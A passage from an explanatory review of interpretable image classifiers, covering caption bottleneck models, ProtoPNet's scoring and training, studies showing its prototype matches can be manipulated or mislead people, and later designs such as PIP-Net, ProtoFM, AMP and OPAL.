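Corrections can make predictions worse here too, as they did for the networks trained on CLIP's labels. Skirzyński and colleagues had a language model choose the concepts for a label-free network on their robots. Correcting every concept to its true value lowered accuracy from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. When a language model also made the corrections, accuracy fell to 41.1 percent.

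Even with good concepts, a language model was a poor substitute for an expert at making corrections. The language model and a simulated expert were each right about 80 percent of the time, but the expert's corrections recovered 42 percent of the possible gain in accuracy, while the language model's recovered only 11 percent. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

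### Passing on a caption instead of scores

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) drops both the list of concepts and the scores. Qwen3-VL, an existing image-and-language model, writes usually five captions for each photograph, using a prompt to describe colours, shapes, textures and parts. A program replaces any class name or broader category with a phrase such as "the object". A separate text model, RoBERTa, then learns to predict the class from the captions alone.

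This network identified 76.9 percent of the CUB birds and 73.9 percent of ImageNet photographs, which is competitive with many bottlenecks that use image features. It was less competitive on flowers, where it identified 84.2 percent and several older bottlenecks exceed 94 percent.

Cagliyan and colleagues tested which phrases in a caption matter by deleting a phrase and measuring how far the score for the correct class fell. They also replaced VLG-CBM's own concepts with these phrases, which raised its accuracy by less than half a point on each of three datasets. Given the results with random units, such small gains are weak evidence that the phrases are better names.

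Another test used the 20 bird species that the network most often got wrong. Adding the top-ranked phrase for the correct species to each caption raised accuracy from 41.7 to 55.5 percent. This confirms that editing the text changes the answer in the expected direction, but the classifier already associated each added phrase with the correct species, and the phrase did not have to be true of the photograph.

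Cagliyan and colleagues call the design "leakage-free by construction". It does remove two important routes for leakage, because the classifier never receives image features or the decimals of a soft score, and training the classifier can't change how Qwen3-VL writes. But a caption can hold far more information than the hundred yes-or-no answers that let Mahinpei and colleagues' network tell odd digits from even ones. Qwen3-VL may also recognise a cardinal and describe a typical one, including a crest that is out of sight. Removing the word "cardinal" from the caption would not remove that information. Blacking out a body part, as Raman and colleagues do, would be a good test, since the caption should then stop mentioning that part.

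A birdwatcher can compare a caption with the photograph and notice, without special knowledge, if it describes a crest that isn't there. It is harder for her to check how the caption leads to a species, because RoBERTa makes that prediction using thousands of internal units that have no names. The label-free network and VLG-CBM instead predict the species with one layer of weights that she can add up by hand.

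## ProtoPNet and whether its similarity scores match human judgement

Prototype networks explain a unit by showing part of a training photograph, rather than by naming a concept as concept bottlenecks do. A user can compare that part side by side with the matching part of a new photograph. The network learns which parts to compare during training, so nobody has to list or label concepts.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known design of this kind, in *This Looks Like That*. They wanted it to reach its answers by comparison, as a radiologist does when comparing a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours. An earlier design by some of the same researchers compared whole images with prototypes and needed an extra component to draw the prototypes. That component failed to produce realistic pictures of natural scenes. ProtoPNet instead compares parts of images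 with its prototypes and takes the pictures of those prototypes from the training set.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such networks, gives three reasons people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the network's last step is a simple weighted sum, its decision uses only the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are built into the design, but whether the prototypes mean anything to a person is less certain, because it depends on whether the network's close matches also look similar to us.

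### From photograph to vote

The backbone turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions and describes each position with a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The list has 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. A prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten of them for each of the 200 species in the CUB bird dataset, which makes 2,000 prototype units. To classify a photograph, the network

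1. computes the squared distance d between each prototype and each of the 49 positions, by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up;
2. turns each d into a similarity score, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero;
3. keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype, which measures how strongly that prototype appears anywhere in the photograph;
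4. multiplies the scores by a set of weights for each species and adds up the results.

The network predicts the species with the highest total. The example below uses the scarlet tanager photograph again, with two prototypes for each of two species. The distances are illustrative, ε is 0.0001, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other.

| Prototype | Smallest d | Score |
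|---|---|---|
| Scarlet tanager: black wing | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Scarlet tanager: head | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Summer tanager: red wing | 1 | 0.69 |
| Summer tanager: head | 0.03 | 3.53 |

The scarlet tanager gets about 7.0 points and the summer tanager 4.2, which gives the scarlet tanager a probability of 94 percent. A user can see that most of the scarlet tanager's lead comes from the wing, and the network can show the wing in the photograph next to the wing in the training set.

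The score rises steeply as d approaches zero. It is 0.69 when d is 1, 2.40 when d is 0.1, 4.61 when d is 0.01, and 9.21 for an exact match. One very close match can therefore outweigh several moderate ones. If glare raised the black wing's d from 0.01 to 0.2, its score would drop to 1.79 and the network would choose the summer tanager by a narrow margin.

A slight change in the backbone's output can turn a poor match into a strong one. If a prototype has 128 numbers and the distance is spread evenly over them, each number is off by about 0.09 in a poor match (d = 1) and by about 0.009 in a strong one (d = 0.01).

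In an example from Chen and colleagues, a clay-coloured sparrow's head scored 3.954 against a head prototype from its own species and 1.447 against one from a Brewer's sparrow. A red-bellied woodpecker's head scored 6.499 against the matching prototype.

### How a prototype gets its picture

Training has three stages, which researchers can repeat. In the first, the program adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, with the final weights fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. The loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers plus two further terms:

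Clst = (1/n) Σ_i min over own prototypes p, min over positions z, of ‖z − p‖²

Sep = −(1/n) Σ_i min over other species' prototypes p, min over positions z, of ‖z − p‖²

Here n is the number of training photographs, i runs over them, and ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance d from before. The clustering term, Clst, gets smaller when every photograph has at least one position close to a prototype of its own species. The separation term, Sep, gets smaller when all positions in a photograph are far from the prototypes of other species.

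For a photograph of a scarlet tanager, clustering pulls the best-matching position and scarlet tanager prototype towards each other. Separation pushes the photograph away from the closest prototype of another species, which might be the summer tanager's head. Both species have red heads, so a red-head prototype would increase the training loss whichever species it was assigned to. Chen and colleagues intended this because they wanted prototypes to capture what is characteristic of one species.

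At the end of this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. The second stage, projection, links it to a photograph. The program searches all training photographs of the prototype's species for the position with the closest list of numbers, and copies that list into the prototype. The prototype is now exactly the backbone's description of a place in a real photograph. To draw it, the program enlarges that photograph's 7 by 7 map of scores to full size and puts a rectangle around the highest-scoring 5 percent of pixels.

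Moving the prototypes could change the network's answers, so Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. If each prototype moves only a short way compared with its distance from the photograph, the total for the correct species can fall by at most

Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where m is the number of prototypes per species and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far they may move. The totals for other species can rise by at most the same amount, so an answer is safe if it leads by 2Δ. With ten prototypes per species, 2Δ lies between about 14 and 16 points whatever the value of δ. The theorem therefore protects only answers with a large lead. It also assumes final weights of exactly 1 and 0.

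The third stage brings the weights close to that assumption. It freezes the rest of the network and retrains the final weights, with a penalty that pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero. Without the penalty, the network might choose a species largely because the bird did not look like the others, which would be a poor explanation.

None of these steps uses human judgements of what looks alike. The losses reward small distances between lists of numbers, and the backbone that produces the lists is an ordinary network with unnamed units. It can give two patches similar lists for any reason that helps to tell species apart. In a deep backbone, the list for each position also depends on pixels well outside the rectangle that the user sees. *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar network for text, with training sentences as prototypes, and acknowledges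 that such designs still rely on a black-box encoder.

### Accuracy beside ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with six backbones and compared each version with an ordinary network of the same type. All the networks used photographs cropped to the bird.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
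| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and raised it slightly with the two oldest backbones. Adding up the totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent, close to the best networks of the time. The combined network still computes a weighted sum of similarity scores, but a user who wanted to check every unit would have to look at about 6,000 prototypes. On uncropped photographs, single networks scored between 72.7 and 75.7 percent.

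This is a good result for a method that needs no labels for body parts, but it is little evidence that the matches make sense, because the final sum doesn't use the pictures. Bottlenecks with random concepts could be accurate for the same reason. Chen and colleagues say they did not try to measure how interpretable individual units are. They show examples in which a prototype's closest matches share an obvious feature, such as the yellow wing stripe of golden-winged warblers, and report that this is generally true.

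### Why two patches match

Even when a match is sensible, the reason for it can be unclear. A prototype that shows the head of a white pelican might respond to the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) developed a way to identify which of these features matter to a prototype.

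Nauta and colleagues alter a photograph by shifting its hue, lowering its saturation, lowering its contrast, warping its shapes or smoothing away its fine texture. The importance of a property for a match is the score for the original photograph minus the score for the altered one, measured at the same position. Suppose a wing's score falls from 4.6 to 1.5 when the hue shifts but only to 4.4 when the shapes are warped. The match is then mainly about colour. To keep the comparison fair, they set the strength of each alteration so that all five change the backbone's output by the same amount on average. They also calculate an overall importance for each prototype by averaging over the training photographs, giving more weight to those that match it well.

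Many of the results agreed with what the pictures suggested, but some would have surprised a user. One prototype showed part of a spotted catbird, which is green, but had a high similarity score with a patch of a different colour on another species. The match was due to texture, contrast and shape, and hue hardly mattered. Another prototype showed red webbed feet, but hue was its most important property, and its best matches among other species were red feet rather than webbed ones. A third seemed to show a red eye, but it matched black-eyed birds with dark and light stripes around the eye.

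In each case the prototype does respond to something in its picture, but the picture doesn't show which property matters, and a person is likely to guess the wrong one. The importance of hue, shape and texture varied a great deal across all 2,000 prototypes, so a user can't learn one rule and apply it to every unit.

Nauta and colleagues also found that, of the 9,000 possible pairs of prototypes from the same species, 63 were identical and another 93 were nearly so. The network counts a match with an identical pair twice, so ten high scores for a species are not always ten separate pieces of evidence.

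The method has limits, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. The alterations overlap, since smoothing the texture can also blur a shape, and there is no correct answer to check the results against. The method can report only the five properties it tests. If a match depends on some other property, the explanation will attribute the match to whichever of the five changes along with that property, or to none of them.

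### A head prototype that matches a stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and patches that look similar to a person also score as similar. They tested each condition separately.

Researchers looked for patches that the network would match to a prototype but a person would not. They started with a photograph that the network classified correctly and one of the prototypes that matched it best, such as a bird's head. A program then adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the prototype's score at another position, such as the stomach, and lower it at the head. It altered only the parts of the photograph involved in the two scores, and it could change each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3 percent of the full brightness range, which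 people can't normally see.

In the examples Hoffmann and colleagues show, the head prototype matched the bird's head before the change and its stomach afterwards, often with a high score. The photographs looked the same and the network still identified the species correctly, so the explanation supported a correct answer with an absurd match.

An appendix reports how often this kind of manipulation works. For each of 200 correctly classified photographs, the program tried to move the match of each of the five best prototypes to another position. It succeeded with at least one of the five for 99.5 percent of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone, and for 93 percent with ResNet-34. This is a looser standard than moving a match from a head to a stomach, because any other position counted.

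The similarity formula in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper uses the plain distance between a position and a prototype, while Chen and colleagues and Nauta and colleagues use the squared distance, so the scores may not be directly comparable. A distance of 0.1 gives a score of 2.40 with the first formula and 4.61 with the second, which squares it to 0.01. Hoffmann and colleagues describe any score of 4 or more as very high, but reaching 4 takes a much closer match under their formula than under Chen and colleagues' original. They say they followed the original set-up exactly, so the difference may be only in how they wrote the formula down. Both formulas give the highest score to the nearest position, so the choice between them doesn't affect where the matches moved.

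Ordinary image networks are vulnerable to the same kind of noise, and Hoffmann and colleagues don't find this result very surprising. When they used noise of the same strength to change these networks' answers, accuracy fell to zero. The experiment therefore shows that building the explanation into the network gives it no special protection, but not that prototypes are more fragile than the rest of the network. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, likewise found that deliberate manipulation can make the explanations of newer prototype networks misleading while their accuracy stays high.

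Hoffmann and colleagues tried a standard defence, adversarial training, in which the network learns from photographs that already contain such noise. The manipulation then worked for only 34 percent of photographs with ResNet-18 and 27 percent with ResNet-34. But accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 percent with ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent with ResNet-34.

### Compression that people can't see

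The claim also fails in the other direction, when two patches look the same to a person but not to the network. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this without specially designed noise. They picked half of the 200 bird species at random and saved all the photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20 percent quality, which leaves traces that people hardly notice. Similar traces could appear by accident if a hospital collected scans of healthy and sick patients from different machines.

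After training ProtoPNets on this mixture, the researchers gave them compressed test photographs and noted the best-matching prototype for each. They then gave the networks the uncompressed originals. In the examples shown, the scores of those prototypes dropped sharply, although the two versions of each photograph look alike. The ranking of the prototypes also changed, so the networks were not simply lowering every score.

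The paper gives changes in score only for individual examples, with no average over the test set. Its accuracy figures cover the whole test set and suggest that the examples are not unusual. The last column shows the results of a remedy in which every training photograph, whatever its species, had a 50 percent chance of being compressed.

| Backbone | Normal training, original photographs | Half the species compressed, same compression in test | Half the species compressed, original photographs | Random compression, original photographs |
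|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

When the test photographs were compressed in the same way, the networks were more accurate than normally trained ones, probably because the compression traces narrowed the choice to half of the species. Without compression, accuracy fell below 50 percent. The photographs of the other half of the species were never compressed, so they were the same in both tests. If the ResNet-18 network still got about 80 percent of those right, it must have got only about a tenth of the rest right.

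A user could not learn this from the explanations. The network would show a bird's head beside a similar head from the training set, and the match would look convincing, but the score depended heavily on compression traces that are not visible in either picture. This is more troubling than the experiment with designed noise, because accidental clues in training data are common and arise without anyone attacking the network. Reliance on such clues is also the kind of flaw that people hope to catch by using an interpretable network.

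Random compression made the scores much steadier in the same example photographs but didn't remove the problem completely. Hoffmann and colleagues write that their countermeasures reduce accuracy. Adversarial training clearly did, but in the table random compression lowered accuracy by at most two points compared with normal training. It is harder to know what to randomise, because the researchers had added the traces themselves, and someone with a real dataset would first have to suspect that they existed.

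### What people make of the matches

Both experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues rely on the reader to agree that a stomach doesn't look like a head. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked a large number of people instead. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in total, recruited through Mechanical Turk. The studies covered four kinds of explanation:

- ProtoPNet, with its prototypes beside the matching parts of the photograph.
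- ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each branch, the network checks whether a prototype is present in the photograph, and the answer decides which branch comes next.
- GradCAM, a heat map of the important regions, which researchers can draw for an ordinary network after training.
- BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions and shows it as a heat map.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The species names were hidden so participants had to use the explanations. The table gives the results for birds, and its last column covers photographs the network classified correctly.

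| Explanation | Believed, when prediction was right | Believed, when prediction was wrong | Picked the right one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

Participants believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. When they used its explanations to choose between four options, they did better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, but were still wrong nearly half the time. The heat maps for an ordinary network helped more. Participants across all the studies still valued explanations. On average, they would have given them up only for a network that was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk use, and 10.9 points in a high-risk one.

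In the agreement task, participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its matching part of the photograph. Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with the networks' scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. When ProtoTree chooses a branch because a prototype is "present", it is therefore using a standard of similarity almost unrelated to the participants'.

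The evidence for ProtoPNet is much weaker. Its scores are not on the same scale between photographs, so Kim and colleagues compared rankings. They found correlations of −0.25 (p = 0.49) in the distinction study and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the agreement study. They conclude that there is a gap between the scores and human judgement because they found "no significant negative correlation", which implies that they coded agreement as a negative value. If so, −0.52 suggests moderate agreement.

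The reported p-values are consistent with about ten data points, perhaps one for each of the ten prototypes in an explanation. With so few points, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be statistically significant. The test could easily have missed a real relationship, so it doesn't show that ProtoPNet's scores are unrelated to human judgement.

Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies. They left out most of ProtoPNet's technical details, and in the distinction task they had participants judge only the last two steps of ProtoTree's tree. They say an ideal evaluation would involve experts in the subject or the network's actual users.

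### Poor matches in a vote that people can follow

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise *HIVE* for asking people to rate similarity on a fine scale, since people use such scales differently. They also object to its use of ProtoPNet's rectangles, because when a prototype responds to scattered bits of background, the smallest rectangle around them can include the bird, which makes the prototype look more sensible than it is. Their study instead outlined the regions that the network responded to.

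Researchers tested ProtoPNet, five later prototype networks and ACE, a method that groups similar pieces of images without classifying them. The pictures showed birds, cars, cats, dogs, and wild relatives of cats and dogs. Participants saw two pairs at a time, each containing a prototype and the part of a photograph that the network had matched to it. They could judge one pair, both or neither to be similar.

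People accepted only 40 percent of ProtoPNet's matches, even though the researchers had chosen prototypes that were important to the network's decision. Of the five later networks, only TesNet did better, with 43 percent. The figures may be a little low, because the instructions also asked people to choose the closer of the two matches, and they may have rejected a fair match because the other was better. But the result for ProtoPNet is far clearer than the one in *HIVE*, and it concerns unmanipulated photographs.

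The prototypes themselves did better than the matches. Participants judged 66 percent of ProtoPNet's to mark a relevant part of the animal or car, and only such a part. A prototype can therefore look perfectly sensible by itself and still have matches that people reject. (A more direct test, which *DisParQ* (2026) uses, is to show people a prototype and four regions of a new photograph, and ask which region the network matched to it.)

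Davoodi and colleagues then asked people to predict the network's answer. Participants saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes for a photograph, the matching regions, the relative strength of each score and a number representing each prototype's class. They predicted ProtoPNet's answer correctly 96 percent of the time. The study included only photographs for which those ten prototypes alone produced the network's usual answer.

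The high score for ProtoPNet is compatible with the 40 percent because participants could predict the network's answer without agreeing with any of the matches. Participants had been told that the network chooses by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are, so if seven of the ten prototypes belonged to class 12, the answer was probably class 12. ProtoPool, a later design, shares prototypes between classes, which makes this counting harder, and people predicted its answers correctly only 49 percent of the time. ProtoPNet's score shows that people can follow its final sum, but the test didn't measure whether they understand why the backbone gives a prototype its score.

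## Whether a prototype keeps pointing to the same part

People rejected most of ProtoPNet's matches, although the prototypes often looked sensible. The rectangle drawn on a photograph may not cover the pixels that produced the similarity score. A prototype may match a wing in one photograph and a foot in the next. Researchers have since tried to design networks that keep each prototype on one part, and have developed measures to check whether it stays there.

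### What the rectangle leaves out

ProtoPNet draws its rectangles by treating each position in its 7 by 7 grid as one tile of the photograph. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a tile is 32 pixels wide, but the backbone's description of that position depends on a much larger area. In VGG-16, one of the backbones Chen and colleagues used, a filter in the first layer covers 3 by 3 pixels. A filter in the second layer takes 3 by 3 outputs of the first as input, and so covers 5 by 5 pixels. Each time the network halves the resolution, later filters widen the area twice as fast. After 13 layers of filters and five halvings, each position depends on a square 212 pixels wide, so a position in the middle of the grid can respond to almost the whole photograph.

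Pixels near the centre of that square usually have the most influence, so the rectangle isn't arbitrary. But when a prototype seems to match a wing, part of its score could come from the head or the background. Enlarging the map from 49 scores to about 50,000 smoothly shaded pixels hides this by making the match look precisely located. Davoodi and colleagues drew their tighter outlines from the same kind of heat map, so those outlines can't show influence from outside them either.

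Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, call this problem spatial misalignment. They cite Sacha and colleagues (2024), who found that prototype networks tend to misplace the regions that matter for an answer. Sacha and colleagues' measures include Prototypical part Location Change. Such a measure is based on the idea that if a prototype used only the marked patch, changes elsewhere in the photograph should not move the match. Concept units did badly on a similar test by Raman and colleagues.

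Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) report in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* that Xu-Darme and colleagues criticised how ProtoPNet and ProtoTree draw their prototypes and proposed using other saliency methods. Schlinge and colleagues use Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which traces a similarity score back through the backbone's layers to the pixels. This can reveal influence from outside the prototype's rectangle, but it adds another explanation that someone has to check.

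### Same part, different photograph

Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed two scores that many later papers use. The consistency score is the share of prototypes that point to the same body part in most photographs of their species. The stability score measures how often a prototype stays on the same part despite random noise added to the photograph.

Both scores need labels for the parts' locations. CUB marks each part with only a point, so researchers draw a box around the point, the same size for a beak as for a wing, and check whether the prototype's best match falls inside it.

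Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, retrained five earlier designs on the same backbones and compared them with their own. The table shows their results on CUB with five prototypes per species and a DINOv2 backbone. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, an image network in which each patch can use information from every other patch. EvalProtoPNet is Huang and colleagues' own design.

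| Network | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.3% | 63.8% | 12.0% | 88.2% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2.8% | 80.4% | 10.3% | 88.1% |
| ProtoPool | 29.3% | 57.5% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| TesNet | 58.6% | 74.6% | 81.9% | 90.4% |
| EvalProtoPNet | 67.8% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 90.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 66.4% | 83.0% | 94.5% | 90.8% |

Distinctiveness measures whether a species' prototypes mark different places. For each photograph, a program draws a box around each prototype's best match. For every pair of boxes, it divides the area they share by the total area they cover. Distinctiveness is 1 minus the average of these values, so five boxes in the same place score 0.

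Accuracy differs by less than three points across the table, while consistency runs from 1 to 68 percent, so a network's accuracy is almost no guide to whether its prototypes keep to one part. Stability can also mislead on its own, because a prototype that stays on the background under noise counts as stable. In the examples Zhu and colleagues show, ProtoPNet's strongest matches lay mostly outside the bird, which may be how it reached a stability of 64 percent with almost no consistent prototypes. ProtoPNet was designed for an older kind of backbone, so this comparison probably shows it at its worst.

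Zhu and colleagues make their prototypes by sorting patches instead of training the prototypes to reduce a loss. They remove the background, divide the patches of each species into five groups of about equal size, and use a running average of each group as a prototype. They then freeze the prototypes and train new layers in the backbone, with a loss that pulls every patch towards its own prototype. When they left out that loss and trained only for correct answers, accuracy hardly changed (90.8 instead of 91.0 percent), but the prototypes were less tied to fixed parts, and consistency fell from 66 to 56 percent.

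### Better prototypes with equally poor matches

Annotated parts are a proxy for what a person would recognise. Davoodi and colleagues' study with human judges suggests that later designs improved the prototypes far more than the matches between prototypes and images.

| Network | Prototypes people accepted | Matches people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
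| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |

Nearly all of TesNet's prototypes marked only a relevant part, but people accepted fewer than half of its matches. The gap between these two rates was even larger for ProtoTree. When participants chose the better of two matches, they preferred TesNet's in 72 percent of its comparisons and ProtoPNet's in 64 percent, so ProtoPNet, the original design, ranked above four of its five successors.

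These networks used a small convolutional backbone, ResNet-18, and not all the pictures were of birds, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Zhu and colleagues' consistency scores. But TesNet ranks above ProtoPNet in both studies, and neither study supports the idea that a newer prototype network is automatically easier to trust.

### Two views of one photograph

PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues presented in 2023, trains its prototypes differently from ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's training rewards a close match between a photograph and any prototype of the right species, wherever in the photograph the match occurs. PIP-Net's training uses two altered views of one photograph, which might differ in crop and colour. The program matches the patches that show the same piece of the bird in both views, and it rewards the network for assigning them to the same prototype.

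Turbé and colleagues use a loss of this kind in their own network, ProtoFM:

L = −(1/I) Σ_i log Σ_d a_{i,d} b_{i,d}

Here I is the number of matching patches, and a_{i,d} and b_{i,d} are the shares of patch i that go to prototype d in the first and second view. In each view, a patch's shares add up to 1. With three prototypes, a patch of wing might get (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) in one view and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in the other. The sum is then 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the second view gives (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) instead, the loss rises to 2.38. If both views divide the patch equally among the prototypes, the loss is 1.10. The loss is lowest when both views assign each patch entirely to the same prototype.

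The network could satisfy the first loss by assigning every patch to a single prototype, so PIP-Net has a second loss that encourages it to use all of them. Neither loss compares different birds, so wings in two photographs get the same prototype only if the backbone already represents them in similar ways.

The scoring is simple, as Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, explain. At each position, the prototypes compete for a total of 1. The network keeps each prototype's highest value anywhere in the photograph, p_d, and computes the total for class k as

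o_k = Σ_d p_d Ω_{d,k}

where no weight Ω may be negative and training pushes most of them to zero. Suppose "red head" scores 0.95 and "black wing" 0.9. If their weights are 2 and 4 for the scarlet tanager, its total is 5.5. If they are 2 and 0 for the summer tanager, its total is 1.9. Black wings can add to the scarlet tanager's total, but they can't count against the summer tanager.

In PIP-Net, classes share prototypes, which shortens the explanations. In Turbé and colleagues' comparison on CUB, PIP-Net had 495 prototypes and used about 4 per answer, while ProtoPNet had 2,000 and used 10. PIP-Net was also more accurate, at 84.3 percent against 79.2, though the two models had different backbones.

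PIP-Net's developers measured purity, the share of a prototype's strongest patches that show its most common part. Michalski and colleagues quote a purity of 0.92 with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone but only 0.63 with ResNet-50, so much of the success depends on the backbone, which is the unexplained part of the network. They also found exceptions in the ConvNeXt-Tiny version, such as a prototype that combined throats and heads of different colours. An average purity of 0.92 allows such exceptions, and a prototype that responds to both red and blue heads could have perfect purity because the measure ignores colour.

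One proposal lets users repair prototypes that respond to more than one concept. A user sorts a prototype's patches into two groups, and the program copies the prototype. It then trains the original on one group and the copy on the other, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Searching for clusters among each prototype's patches suggests which prototypes need splitting. This method corrects individual units, but someone still has to decide what counts as one concept.

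### Consistent prototypes that miss the deciding feature

Testers often check an explanation by deleting the pixels it marks and seeing whether the network's answer changes. But a photograph with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the hole itself may affect the answer. Turbé and colleagues therefore tested four prototype networks on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds in 50 classes built from 26 parts. The researchers knew the exact position of every part and which parts distinguish one class from another.

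PIP-Net's prototypes were very consistent on these birds, but the network scored zero on target sensitivity, which measures whether an explanation picks out the parts known to separate the classes. A prototype can land on the foot every time and still fail to show the feature that decided the answer. Researchers had to adapt the test to prototype networks, which may partly explain the exact zero, but the result is still a reason not to judge PIP-Net by how tidy its patches look.

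ProtoViT, a 2024 design that uses vision transformers, did well on many of the measures, but the same prototype often pointed to different parts of the bird. On average, 504 prototypes made some contribution to an answer, too many for anyone to inspect.

A typical explanation from a prototype network is a score sheet listing the three or four strongest prototypes. Turbé and colleagues found that these often account for less than half of the prediction. For example, if four prototypes contribute 0.75 points each and 500 others contribute 0.01 each, the sheet accounts for 3 points out of 8, or 37.5 percent. The researchers call this share the Score Explained by Composition and recommend printing it on every score sheet.

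The omitted prototypes can determine the answer. When Davoodi and colleagues kept only ProtoPool's ten strongest prototypes for each photograph, just 12 percent of its answers on the birds stayed the same. With 100 of its 202 prototypes, 39 percent did.

Turbé and colleagues' own network, ProtoFM, needs about six of its 74 prototypes for an answer on CUB. On FunnyBirds it had the highest overall explanation score of the networks they tested. Its stability was 0.99, but its consistency, at 0.65, was lower than PIP-Net's. ProtoFM keeps its backbone frozen. It doesn't copy its prototypes from training patches, so a user sees several typical patches instead of one exact source.

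A network can do well on one measure and badly on another, so Schlinge and colleagues built QuanProto, a toolkit of 22 measures, 13 of them new. They apply it to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets. In one, the animals' backgrounds differ between training and testing, which should expose prototypes that rely on the background. Another asks the networks to name the animals' visible attributes, and a photograph usually shows several. The team also tests ProtoPNet before and after pruning, which Chen and colleagues suggested for removing prototypes of the background.

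### Keeping prototypes at right angles

Two designs from 2026 try to stop a class's prototypes from converging on one feature. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute this convergence to neural collapse. Late in training, a network tends to give all images of a class nearly the same internal description, because that makes the classes easy to separate. If every patch of a scarlet tanager had the same description, all its prototypes would converge on it. Jia and colleagues call this a geometric inevitability, which seems too strong, because TesNet only penalises similar prototypes in its loss and still reached 82 percent distinctiveness in Zhu and colleagues' tests, though only 41 percent with three prototypes per species.

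Jia and colleagues' network, AMP, replaces the penalty with a strict rule. The prototypes of a class form the columns of a matrix U that must satisfy

UᵀU = I

This means that every prototype has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The set of all such matrices is called the Stiefel manifold, and the program returns U to it after each training step. The total for a class is

z = Σ_k σ_k max over positions of (u_k · f)²

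where f is the backbone's description of a position, u_k is a prototype and σ_k is its weight. Training can reduce a weight to exactly zero, which removes the prototype. Each class starts with ten, and most bird photographs end up using three.

Prototypes at right angles to each other don't necessarily point to different places on the bird. Suppose f is (3, 1) and the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their squared dot products with f are 9 and 1, which add up to 10. If we turn both prototypes by 45 degrees, the squares become 8 and 2, which still add up to 10. With equal weights, the total at that position is the same for both pairs, so the network can't use it to learn which pair corresponds to real parts. AMP therefore also needs two losses that concentrate each prototype's heat map and penalise overlap between maps. Squaring also makes a product of −3 count as much as one of 3, so a prototype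 could in principle respond equally to two opposite features.

Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, don't learn the prototypes at all. They give each class five fixed axes of its own, so the 200 bird species have 1,000 axes, all at right angles. The backbone learns to place evidence on the axes of the correct class. At each position, the axes compete for a total of 1, as in PIP-Net, and each keeps its highest value. The network then chooses the class whose target point is closest:

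a_c = (1/√5)(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅)

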